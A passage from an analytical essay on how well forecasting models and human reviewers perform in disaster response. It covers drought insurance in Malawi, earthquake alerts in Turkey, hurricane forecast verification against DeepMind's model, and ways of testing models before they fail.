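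ActionAid said the insurance had failed Malawi. The payout covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response and arrived after the months when it would have been most useful. Reeves calls the model a "black box" and criticises the lack of an agreed procedure for reviewing decisions not to pay. He also cites a cost-benefit analysis, requested by African Risk Capacity itself, which concluded that insurance is the wrong way to pay for losses expected every five years or more often. Malawi's policy was designed for a one-in-five-year drought, so this criticism would hold even if the model had been right. ActionAid favours other kinds of support over insurance, but the officials and experts Reeves interviewed also said they would not renew the policy, and Malawi did not renew it.

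African Risk Capacity replied that the model had worked as expected with the information it was given, and that the investigation had confirmed it was "a robust modelling platform". That description is hard to reconcile with a hundredfold change in the estimate after one correction. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis* (Bavandi, 2017), a World Bank review that the insurer had requested, defines a robust model as one whose loss estimates change only slightly when people make small changes or mistakes in using it. The five-day review found that the choice of crop-water index alone made a major difference to the estimates, though it did not test whether they were accurate.

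African Risk Capacity's *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017) describes the insurer's changes, including a committee of outside specialists for each country and a checklist that highlights the most important assumptions. The insurer also planned to build tests of those assumptions into the software and invite farmers' groups and seed associations to help set up the model. A second start date for policies, in October, would give countries in southern and eastern Africa more time to check their data.

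Africa RiskView calculates a crop's water supply using fixed rules rather than machine learning, but a machine-learning model could fail in the same way. If it learned the link between rain and hunger from years when farmers grew slow-maturing maize, it would apply that link to a season when they didn't. Reeves reports that African Risk Capacity itself suggested the error arose because the people setting up the model had concentrated on matching past droughts instead of checking what farmers were currently growing. Training likewise fits a machine-learning model to past data, and testing it on those same droughts would not have revealed the error.

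### Earthquake alerts in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system has seconds to act instead of months. It detects an earthquake that has already begun, rather than predicting one, and estimates where the shaking will spread. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, explains that a phone lying still can sense the first, faster waves and notify a server. The server combines reports from many phones to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, then sends alerts ahead of the slower, more damaging waves. A "Be Aware" alert warns of light shaking. A "Take Action" alert, for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

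At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey. It was the first of two large earthquakes that day, which together killed more than 55,000 people. Google's earthquake alert system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. The scale is logarithmic, so the earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as even the higher estimate implied. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent only 469 Take Action alerts, although 10 million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds' warning. About half a million people got a quieter alert, which was unlikely to wake them. After the second earthquake, the system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under 4 million of the quieter kind.

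Google told the BBC in 2023 that its earthquake alert system had performed well. Google's researchers explained the failure two years later in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three causes: the system analysed too short a stretch of data to register the earthquake's full strength, too many phones sent unreliable readings, and the weaker alerts made phones vibrate, which interfered with the readings used to estimate the shaking.

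When the researchers reran the first earthquake with a revised algorithm, the system generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. This shows that the phones had collected enough information for a much better warning. The rerun is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in the next large earthquake, because the researchers revised the algorithm knowing what had gone wrong in this one.

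A magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 was a more independent test. Google's researchers report in Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, that the system detected the earthquake in about five seconds and alerted more than 16 million phones. They compared the alerted areas with where people lived and where the ground shook. They calculated that timely alerts covered 90% of the people in areas that shook or got an alert. Another 9% were in areas that shook without an alert, and about 1% were in areas that got an alert but did not shake.

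These figures are for the Be Aware alert. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, which is supposed to trigger a Take Action alert. Only about 1% of them were in the area that got this alert, and it reached them 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking. Most had already received the quieter Be Aware alert. The system's final magnitude estimate was 6.04, and this error of less than 0.2 made the Take Action area far too small.

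Stogaitis reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. This is an improvement, but errors on rare, very large earthquakes have little effect on the median, and it doesn't measure whether the right alert reaches people in danger in time.

### How often do triggers get it right?

Nobody appears to have published a tally of hits, misses and false alarms across anticipatory-action schemes. Thompson and Gibbins found in a survey that agencies do not routinely check how well their forecasts predict the quantity that releases the money. Many choose a forecast because it is available and comes from a reputable provider. The survey was small and not representative, but its respondents included people who design and run these schemes.

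Payout records generally don't show how many disasters went unpaid. In African Risk Capacity's first season, three of the four insured countries received a total of $26 million, having paid $8 million in premiums. In the next season, none of the seven insured countries qualified for a payout until the insurer corrected the model for Malawi. An earlier scheme in Malawi ran for four years without paying out, despite droughts, because it used average rainfall for the whole country and enough rain always fell somewhere to keep the average up.

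There is better evidence that early aid helps once it arrives. In Bangladesh, researchers from Oxford and the Centre for Disaster Protection found that three months after an extreme flood, families who had received cash before it were eating better than families who had not. The benefit was largest for those who got the money earliest. Before Typhoon Man-yi reached the Philippines in November 2024, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) helped fishers move 283 boats to safety. The work was finished eight hours before the storm struck, and the fishers were back at work within about a week, the Inquirer reported.

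*Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises* (Gaus, Steets and Kröner, 2026), an independent evaluation of German-funded schemes, concluded that early action had reduced losses but achieved only part of the possible savings. It found no negative effects in the three countries visited. Studies like these measure the value of early funding, but they usually examine places where a trigger was met, so they provide little evidence about the disasters that triggers missed.

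### Automatic release or human judgement

Nobody can review an earthquake alert that has to go out within seconds. People have time to intervene before a storm or drought, but a fixed trigger prevents officials from arguing or stalling until it is too late to act. Some disasters have followed correct warnings that people ignored. In November 2025, forecasts of Typhoon Uwan met the Philippine trigger four days before the expected landfall. The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* (2025) reports that the agency began sending cash the same day and reached 210,000 people. The United Nations says its emergency fund acted two minutes after confirmation that the threshold had been met.

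Aid can still reach people late after a payout is triggered. African Risk Capacity aims to get aid to people within 120 days of the trigger, but Reeves reports that two of its three payouts before the one to Malawi missed that target.

Insurance schemes also use fixed rules because, according to Thompson and Gibbins, global insurers will take on a scheme's risk only if an objective measurement decides the payout. Germany, one of African Risk Capacity's main funders, said in November 2016 that it did not want Malawi's case to become a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met. If every bad season led to negotiations, insurers would probably charge more or withdraw.

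A committee can consider information that no trigger includes. The Start Fund, which aid charities use for smaller emergencies, relies on a rotating group of experts. It has released money ahead of an expected disease outbreak in Madagascar and a rise in displacement into Costa Rica. Some human judgement is unavoidable for war, where the UN's 2022 review advised against relying on models alone. Thompson and Gibbins note that committees can also be slower and less consistent than triggers, and prone to bias.

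Schemes in the Philippines let people release aid when the automatic rule would not. In October 2022, the forecast for Typhoon Paeng met the Red Cross's threshold only 56 hours before landfall, later than its plan allowed. The Philippine Red Cross asked to go ahead anyway and got permission, according to the *Philippines Typhoon Paeng EAP Early Action Update*. In another exception, the World Food Programme gave out cash before Typhoon Uwan in regions outside the UN fund's plan. If such a decision is wrong, it costs money but does not delay aid that the trigger would have released. Letting people block a payout is riskier because it brings back the delays that triggers are meant to avoid.

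Malawi's case supports a right to appeal. In May 2016, the model's estimate and the national committee's differed by a factor of more than 300, but the policy had no procedure for resolving the difference. ActionAid and the insurer still disagree about what happened next. A senior official told Reeves that the insurer had refused a review and that the government had to appeal to the insurer's board. The insurer said there was no negotiation, only an agreement to correct the crop used in the model. If the policy had set a deadline for reviewing large disagreements, it could have saved months and still left ordinary payouts to the model.

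### When a warning changes the outcome

A good forecast, like a good hunger assessment, can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 districts an 80% chance of a food crisis, so that about 80 would have one without help. Aid reaches all 100 districts and prevents half of the crises. An evaluator who compares the remaining 40 crises with the forecasts will conclude that the model exaggerated the risk.

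If the developers retrain the model on those records, it will forecast 40% in the same conditions, because aid triggered by its earlier forecasts prevented some of the crises. That is below the 50% trigger, so no aid will go out the next time, and about 80 districts will have a crisis.

How much acting on a forecast interferes with checking it depends on what the model predicts. Sending cash to a family does not weaken a typhoon, so forecasters can still compare their predictions with measured wind speeds. But food aid changes how many people go hungry, so forecasters can't check a hunger forecast against later hunger records in the same way.

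Alerts can also disturb the measurements needed for the next alert. Two minutes after the April 2025 earthquake, Google's system estimated an aftershock's magnitude at 4.13 and sent no alert, while agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people may have been handling their phones because of the first alert, which would have left fewer phones stationary to detect the aftershock. Lingering waves from the main earthquake also made the aftershock harder to measure.

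Evaluators can judge a forecast that prompted aid by looking at similar people who received none. In southern Madagascar, a drought score combines weather forecasts with measurements of crops, food prices and household hunger, and agencies can act when a district's score reaches 55%. Three districts reached that level in July 2023, and a working group confirmed the decision to act. PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action for drought in Southern Madagascar* reports that 78% of the households that received aid planted crops, compared with 60% of a control group. The aided households also scored about 12% better on a measure of food consumption. If the two groups were similar to begin with, the control group's harvests and hunger are a fairer test of the drought forecast than those of the aided households.

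## Do human forecasters improve on the models?

Letting people overrule a model improves forecasts only if people are more accurate than the model when they overrule it. Hurricane forecasting offers the best test of this. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts every storm's position and wind speed every six hours, and after each season it scores its own forecasts and the models' against what happened.

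### Hurricane tracks

*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model for the same storms at the same times. The table gives the average error in position, in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
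|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 18% smaller three days ahead but slightly larger five days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the two had about the same errors for the first day and a half, but DeepMind's were 27% smaller by day four. The five-day averages come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, so a few hard-to-predict storms could shift them.

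DeepMind's lead continued in 2026. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports forecast errors compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days and led at most forecast ranges for the second year. It was still ahead in both oceans in mid-October, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). The Hurricane Center published its 2025 scores at the end of March 2026, so official figures for the whole 2026 season are probably some months away. Most of the evidence will come from the Pacific, because only one of the Atlantic's ten named storms became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

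Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model, which Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarises. Their involvement matters less than it might elsewhere, since anyone can measure how far a storm was from its forecast position.

Forecasters could often see DeepMind's forecast before issuing their own, although forecasts from some AI models did not reliably arrive on time in 2025. The comparison therefore tests whether experts with access to this model and a dozen others do better than the model alone. On tracks, they mostly did not. That is understandable for 2025, because nobody had yet seen the new model perform through a full season.

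The forecasters did improve on their older tools. HCCA is an automatic blend that weights several models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. The official Atlantic track forecast beat it at every range except five days. But blending gets harder to justify when one model is much better than the rest. If two unbiased forecasts have typical errors of $\sigma_{\text{better}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{worse}}$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the worse forecast deserves some weight only if

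$$\rho<\frac{\sigma_{\text{better}}}{\sigma_{\text{worse}}}$$

DeepMind's three-day forecasts in the Atlantic had an average error of 66.5 nautical miles, compared with 87.4 for HCCA, a ratio of 0.76. If those averages roughly reflect typical error, a forecaster who mixes in HCCA will make DeepMind's forecast worse on average unless the correlation between the two sets of errors is below about 0.76.

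Wallace Hogsett, then the Hurricane Center's science officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The center's tables contradict this for 2025 track forecasts at most ranges.

### Hurricane strength

Human forecasters did better on wind speed. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast and DeepMind's model were about equally accurate, and both had an average error of 14.6 knots three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at every range, with an average error at three days of 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for DeepMind. In Franklin's figures for 2026, DeepMind was about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was more accurate than both. DeepMind may have contributed to HCCA's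 accuracy, since some of the center's blends now include its model.

Forecasters have also been better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues scored forecasts for the storms of 2023–25 by dividing the number of correct forecasts by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. The official forecasts scored higher than the models in both oceans and predicted a larger share of the events. DeepMind's model ran only in the last of those three seasons, so the comparison is mainly with older models.

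One likely reason is that the specialists have information the models lack. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center said in The Straits Times that an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. The same pattern appeared with Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026. Conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start. But the center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did, the center's director Michael Brennan said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

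### Correcting the European model

The storm tracks forecast by the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, were about as good as DeepMind's in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than climatology, a baseline that uses only what past storms have typically done. Forecasters who used AIFS needed to know this, since anyone who trusted its winds because its tracks were good would have expected far too weak a storm.

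In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) write that the model's grid is too coarse to resolve the core of a cyclone, and that training it to produce a single best forecast smooths away the strongest winds. The grid can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's model has about the same resolution, 28 kilometres. DeepMind also trained its model on a historical database of nearly 5,000 storms. In a separate experiment, ECMWF tested the last phase of training, in which the network forecasts from its own output. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that leaving this phase out greatly reduced the bias and kept most of the gain in track accuracy.

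The same weakness appears across several AI models and outside the tropics. *Northern hemisphere midlatitude cyclone intensity biases in machine learning weather prediction models* compared seven AI models on more than 1,000 winter storms and found that all of them forecast peak winds that were too weak, even at short range. ECMWF's physics-based model did not have this bias.

Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained a second system to predict AIFS's errors, without changing AIFS itself. One part uses decision trees on figures such as a storm's forecast track and strength, and the other is a neural network that uses the winds, temperature and humidity around the storm. They trained the system on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 2025 cyclones.

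| AIFS forecasts of 2025 cyclones | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias in wind speed | about −29 knots | about −2 knots |
| Error during rapid intensification | about 70 knots | about 23 knots |

Overall, the correction cut the error in forecasts of storm strength to roughly a third of what it had been. The corrected forecasts were about as accurate as those from Google's model and, in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the official forecasts. During rapid intensification, they were almost as accurate as the human forecasters' predictions.

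The developers trained the August 2026 version only on AIFS Single, which produces one forecast. Hurricane forecasters use the AIFS ensemble more, but the developers had not yet trained a version for it. They had tried the prototype on ensemble forecasts of Hurricane Fausto that July. The prototype was also not running in real time. WPLG Local 10 therefore advised caution about the ensemble's wind forecasts for the rest of the 2026 season.

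A forecaster on shift who had learned that AIFS's winds were too low could also have raised them by hand. But once people have found a bias this regular, a program can correct it every time, and the forecaster's attention is more useful on storms that behave unusually.

### Hurricane Lowell and the cost of changing course

The Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because an official who orders an evacuation cannot easily reverse it six hours later. When a model's track jumps, forecasters usually move the official track part of the way and wait to see whether the next run confirms the change. In Cangialosi and colleagues' comparison, which did not include DeepMind, this made the official track more consistent than the leading models and blends in 2023–25.

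Forecasters who adjust slowly to a new model run do not always lose accuracy. The condition for blending two models also applies to blending a model's latest run with the previous one. Staying near the earlier forecast helps if much of the jump between runs is random error, but hurts if the new run reflects a real change. The forecaster has to decide before knowing which it is.

Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in early September 2026. On 3 September the National Hurricane Center described a wide range of possible turns, called its forecast low-confidence and kept the five-day position close to the previous one. Two days later it gave the track a "slight eastward nudge" to follow the models. The forecast track kept shifting east, and the storm's centre eventually passed close to Niihau, the westernmost of the main islands. Kauai suffered damaging winds, heavy rain and a storm surge.

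DeepMind's track errors, averaged over the storm, were clearly smaller than those of the official forecast. But its forecasts of Lowell's position at closest approach jumped around, while the official ones moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had converged on the right track faster and with better timing. These findings can all hold because an average over all of a storm's forecasts can hide how they performed at the moment that mattered most to Hawaii.

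The gradual approach also had a drawback. Norcross, in *Hurricane Lowell moving away from Hawaii while the Atlantic sleeps*, notes that the storm passed over the edge of the forecast cone published the Friday before. The center sizes the cone's circles to contain two-thirds of past errors, so this was not a failure by the cone's own definition. But someone on Kauai who treated the cone as the danger zone would have had less time to prepare.

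Brennan says that, beyond the track, forecasters provide continuity and translate the storm forecast into the hazards people will face. Neither affects the average track error, so we can't use that score to judge whether they are worth a less accurate track. We would have to compare how people respond to a steady forecast and to a more accurate one that shifts more between updates.

### Experts, crowds and models on conflict

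Conflict forecasters rarely get the kind of feedback that hurricane specialists get every six hours. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) collected forecasts from 284 political experts over many years and found that simple statistical extrapolation was more accurate than the experts. Conflict models also have trouble beating simple baselines.

It is less clear whether a crowd does better than professional analysts. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared US intelligence reports with a market in which intelligence staff traded on the same questions. Reports seldom give probabilities, so five analysts who had not written the reports estimated the probability each one implied. The market was significantly more accurate than these estimates.

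Mandel (2019) replied in a commentary on their study, *Too soon to tell*, that the five analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and marginally better after they had read the reports. The probabilities the analysts attributed to the reports also correlated strongly with their personal views, so those probabilities may not have measured what the reports meant.

Mandel's objection seems to me decisive against the claim that crowds beat reports, but it does not show that the reports were accurate.

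The reports' authors would have had to state probabilities of their own for a fair test.

The evidence for combining people with models is stronger. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by a US intelligence research agency, 1,085 volunteers forecast 398 real events over eight months. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports that a system combining human and machine forecasts beat one that used only human forecasts. Skilled forecasters also did better when they saw a model's forecast than when they saw only historical data. The questions ranged well beyond war, so the results do not show that people can warn of new conflicts that models miss.

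Language models have since joined such contests. On ForecastBench in October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) outperformed the best language model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. The gap had been narrowing, and the organisers' straight-line projection was that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026. The October 2025 ranking is therefore a poor guide to today's models, and it also covers many subjects besides conflict.

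### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Reviewers can also fail by accepting automated output without checking it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about two-thirds followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it. The students were not trained pilots, but the experiment shows that people may not use correct information even when it is on the screen.

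People can also trust a model too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm aversion* that people who had watched a model make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Forecasters at a weather service could similarly discount a good model for years after one large miss.

An obvious error got through in January 2026, when a US National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map with invented town names, including "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod", The Washington Post reported. The weather service said that a local office had used AI to make the base map, and it corrected the post. The error was in the map, not in a forecasting model, and anyone who knew the area could have spotted it by reading the labels.

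### Valencia, October 2024

In the Valencia floods, the authorities received the forecast in time but alerted the public too late. Spain's weather agency, AEMET, raised its rain warning for parts of the province to red, the highest level, shortly after 07:30 on 29 October. The regional government, which was responsible for alerting the public, sent an alert to mobile phones at 20:11, more than 12 hours later. By then, water had trapped many people in cars, garages and ground-floor homes. More than 220 people died in the province.

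The regional government blamed the river authority, which it said had gone more than two hours that afternoon without telling it how fast the water in the Poyo ravine was rising. The forecast was also far from perfect, since the red warning was for 180 millimetres in 12 hours and a station at Turís recorded over 770 millimetres that day. Still, the forecasts were good enough to act on, and the University of Valencia had cancelled its classes because of them. A more accurate model might have made the danger harder to dismiss, but officials would still have had to send the alert.

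### When review helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The hurricane results fit this fairly well. Forecasters improve accuracy on rapid intensification, where they have live observations and years of practice making forecasts that are scored. On tracks a few days ahead, they would now usually do better to stay close to DeepMind's forecast unless they have a specific reason to depart from it, such as an aircraft report the model did not receive. If they depart from it to keep the forecast steady, their aim is something other than accuracy, and they should judge the change by whether it helps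 people make better decisions.

Models predict new wars poorly enough that human judgement could plausibly help, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Reviewers would need to record probabilities in advance and score them, as the Hurricane Center does, to show whether their judgement is better than confident guessing.

Human review does harm when it replaces a better forecast with a worse one, or when people wrongly assume that somebody has checked a product. It can also do harm when every judgement is reasonable but the decision takes too long.

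## Which checks find faults before they do harm?

A forecaster on shift has minutes or hours to judge a forecast, too little time to find a leak in the training data or a wrong assumption about maize. People have to find such faults while they are still deciding whether to use the model.

### Outside review

In *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data drafted a three-step procedure for reviewing other organisations' models. The centre said the aid sector had no common standard at the time for judging a model's technical quality. It expected each review to take one to two months.

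The first is a readiness check. Staff call the organisation that submitted the model and ask what the model predicts, what action the forecasts will inform, and whether reviewers can see the code and data.

Three unpaid experts from outside that organisation then review the model. The technical reviewer examines the data and methods and, where possible, reruns the code. The relevance reviewer considers whether anyone could act on the output, which depends on having resources such as local staff and a fund that uses the forecasts. The ethics reviewer fills in a grid that shows how each kind of error would affect each group of people. For example, the people at risk may find a missed crisis unacceptable, while a donor may object more to a false alarm. Finally, the reviewers discuss their findings and the centre writes a report.

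This kind of review can find faults in a model's design and documentation. The technical checklist covers how the developers handled missing data and how they split the data for training and testing. The leak in the civil war studies came from the order of those two steps, but the checklist would accept "we estimated the missing values with a random forest" as an entry, which doesn't reveal the order. To find the leak, the reviewer would have to ask which step came first or read the code.

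The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* describes an early review, carried out in 2020 by the UN refugee agency's innovation team, which had built Jetson. The team found that Foresight's developers understood and documented the displacement model's scope well, but that gaps in the data prevented it from capturing sudden displacement. An agency that read the review would know not to rely on Foresight for early warning of a new exodus. The centre later split its review process into five steps and moved the ethics review after the technical one.

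Foresight did not get an ethics review, because nobody had yet decided what actions its forecasts would lead to. That is reasonable for an experimental model, but it means an agency could start using such a model informally before anyone had considered who would be harmed by its errors.

Outside review also exposed the Philippine typhoon model's weakness on storms that strengthen rapidly.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data published its review of CAST, ACLED's conflict model, in September 2024. By then ACLED had been issuing CAST forecasts for more than a year, so any fault the reviewers found could already have affected users. The Centre's *Model Report* page for CAST links to reports on four other models: the typhoon model, one for monitoring displacement, one for population movements, and Cider.

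Only five reports have been published, but there may have been more reviews. Under the 2019 draft, review is voluntary, and the organisation that submits a model decides whether to publish the results. It can keep a bad review private, so the published reports cannot show how often reviewers find serious faults. The procedure also does not require anyone to check later whether the model's forecasts came true, so the reviews do not produce evidence that reviewed models are more reliable.

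### Retraining without famous storms

A weather model's documentation will not show how it handles a storm unlike any in its training data. *More extreme weather is coming* (Nath, 2026) describes a test that a group at Oxford University has proposed. Developers would remove an agreed set of "iconic" extreme events from the training data and use them only for testing. The set could include the Great Storm of 1987 in southern England and Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. An event would qualify if it broke a record or was highly unusual, for instance in its rainfall or path, regardless of how well anyone had forecast it.

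The training data for AIFS include both storms, so a good forecast of Sandy could partly come from memorization. To rule that out, the developers would have to retrain the model without the data from Sandy, start it from the conditions a few days before landfall, and compare its forecast with what happened. They should also remove the days on either side of the storm, which contain much of the same weather.

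An agreed list of test events would make studies easier to compare. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes that studies of AI models and extremes have reached seemingly conflicting conclusions and differ in their data, definitions of an extreme and measures of error. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) already offers a common set of high-impact events that users can sort by type and region. However, its developers tested existing models on these events without retraining any.

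Removing a single storm from the training data is a weaker test than it may seem. GraphCast forecast Dubai's record rain because its training data contained similar storms elsewhere, and a model retrained without Sandy could likewise learn from every other hurricane. A good forecast of Sandy would show that the model can handle a storm it was not trained on, but not that it can handle one stronger than all the storms it was trained on. Testing that requires removing a whole class of events, as Sun and colleagues did with strong hurricanes.

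*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) applied such a test to StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. The researchers withheld the most extreme storms, using a rule fixed beforehand, and used StormGen to generate 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. StormGen did not do systematically worse on more severe storms. This is more encouraging than the hurricane result, but StormGen had an easier task because it was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that one is coming.

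The test would also need to include ordinary days and near misses, so that models that always exaggerate don't score well. A few dozen events are too few to rank similar models reliably, so the results would be more useful for finding gross failures than for choosing the best model.

Weather services would probably want the famous storms back in the training data before using a model, since examples of extremes are scarce. The model in daily use would then differ from the one that passed the test. Wessel and colleagues suggest drawing unseen test events from the large sets of simulations that climate scientists have already run, which contain extreme weather that could have happened but did not. Testing on these would not require withholding real storms from training, though the results would depend on how realistic the simulations are.

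Nath also wants AI models to alert a human expert when the weather differs greatly from their training data. This could have helped with the FourCastNet version trained without strong hurricanes, because its global scores did not reveal a problem. But it is hard to decide what counts as different. An alert based on local records would have gone off for the Dubai storm, even though GraphCast forecast it well. Nath reports no tests of such an alert.

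### Publishing forecasts before the outcome

Retraining can remove an event from a model's training data, but the developers still know what happened and may adjust the model until it predicts the event correctly. Publishing the forecast before the event prevents this, as well as the kind of leakage that inflated the civil war results, because nobody knows the outcome yet. The model can use only the records that existed when the forecast was made, including their gaps, and the developers cannot quietly drop a forecast that performs badly.

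In the VIEWS challenge, which applied this check by requiring teams to submit their forecasts in advance, conflict forecasts did far worse than in tests on past wars.

Developers can still mislead people with forecasts published in advance if they choose the measure of success afterwards or mention only the forecasts that came true. They should also set the scoring rule and baseline in advance, and keep every forecast available. ACLED publishes new CAST forecasts each week alongside accuracy figures for earlier ones. Those figures are a better guide to CAST's accuracy than its exactly correct forecast for one Brazilian state.

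The main drawback of publishing forecasts in advance is the wait for enough results to judge them. Suppose 150 countries have been at peace for more than two years, and each has a 0.5% chance of conflict in any month. On average, 0.75 new conflicts would start each month, so it would take about five and a half years to collect 50. By then the developers would probably have replaced the model several times. Advance publication works much faster for daily temperature or rainfall, where one season can provide thousands of results. Even there, it cannot reveal faults in the records, because the forecasts and their later scores depend on the same records.

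### Running physics-based and AI models together

Weather services can also compare an AI forecast with a physics-based one before the weather arrives. If only the physics-based model forecasts a record, forecasters have reason to look more closely. Comparing the forecast with a second AI model's may be less useful, since Zhang and colleagues found signs that AI models miss the same records.

How much the second model helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 40% of records. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 16%, so forecasters who heed a warning from either model will catch 84%. If the two always miss the same records, forecasters will still catch only 60%. Either way, they will have to deal with false alarms from both models.

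AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model start from the same analysis, so an error in it could mislead both without making them disagree. India's monsoon programme partly avoided this problem by using two AI models that started from different analyses, one European and one American (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*).

The extra energy needed to run both kinds of model depends on which one a service already has. The AI model AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy a physics-based model needs for a forecast, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. A centre that already runs a physics-based model can therefore add an AI model for about 0.1% more energy per forecast. For a country that has only an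 AI model, adding a physics-based one would multiply energy use by about a thousand and require a supercomputer. But somebody has to keep a physics-based system running anyway, as long as AI models need its analyses to start from.

A trial alongside the old system can miss faults. AIFS still had its rainfall fault when it became operational after a long public trial. There is also little evidence on how often disagreement between two models leads forecasters to better decisions. The comparisons of record-breaking weather score the models, not the warnings people issued after seeing both models' forecasts.

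### Building a monsoon forecast around farmers

A model can pass all these tests and still predict something its users do not need. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, which researchers had designed around the farmers' decisions.

Farmers who plant after the first rain can lose their crop if a long dry spell follows. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) had long forecast when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but this date has little to do with when the rains reach other regions. The department gave those regions only a few days' notice. Farmers need more than that to change crops, rent more land or look for work in a city.

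*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) defines its forecast target, the monsoon's local arrival, as the first day of a five-day wet spell that is heavy enough by local standards and is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days. Farmers in focus groups said they did not regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon, so the researchers counted only dates after the meteorological department had declared the monsoon's arrival in Kerala.

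They also needed a baseline that reflected what farmers already knew. The usual one is how often the rains have arrived on each date in the past, but it takes no account of whether they have already come this year. The researchers corrected for this with a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{arrival next week}\mid\text{none so far})=\frac{P(\text{arrival next week})}{P(\text{none so far})}$$

In one region of central India, the usual baseline gives a 9% chance that the rains will arrive in the week after 26 June. That figure is calculated over all years, including the roughly four in five when the rains have already come by then. For a farmer who is still waiting on that date, the chance is 42%.

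### Testing the models on past monsoons

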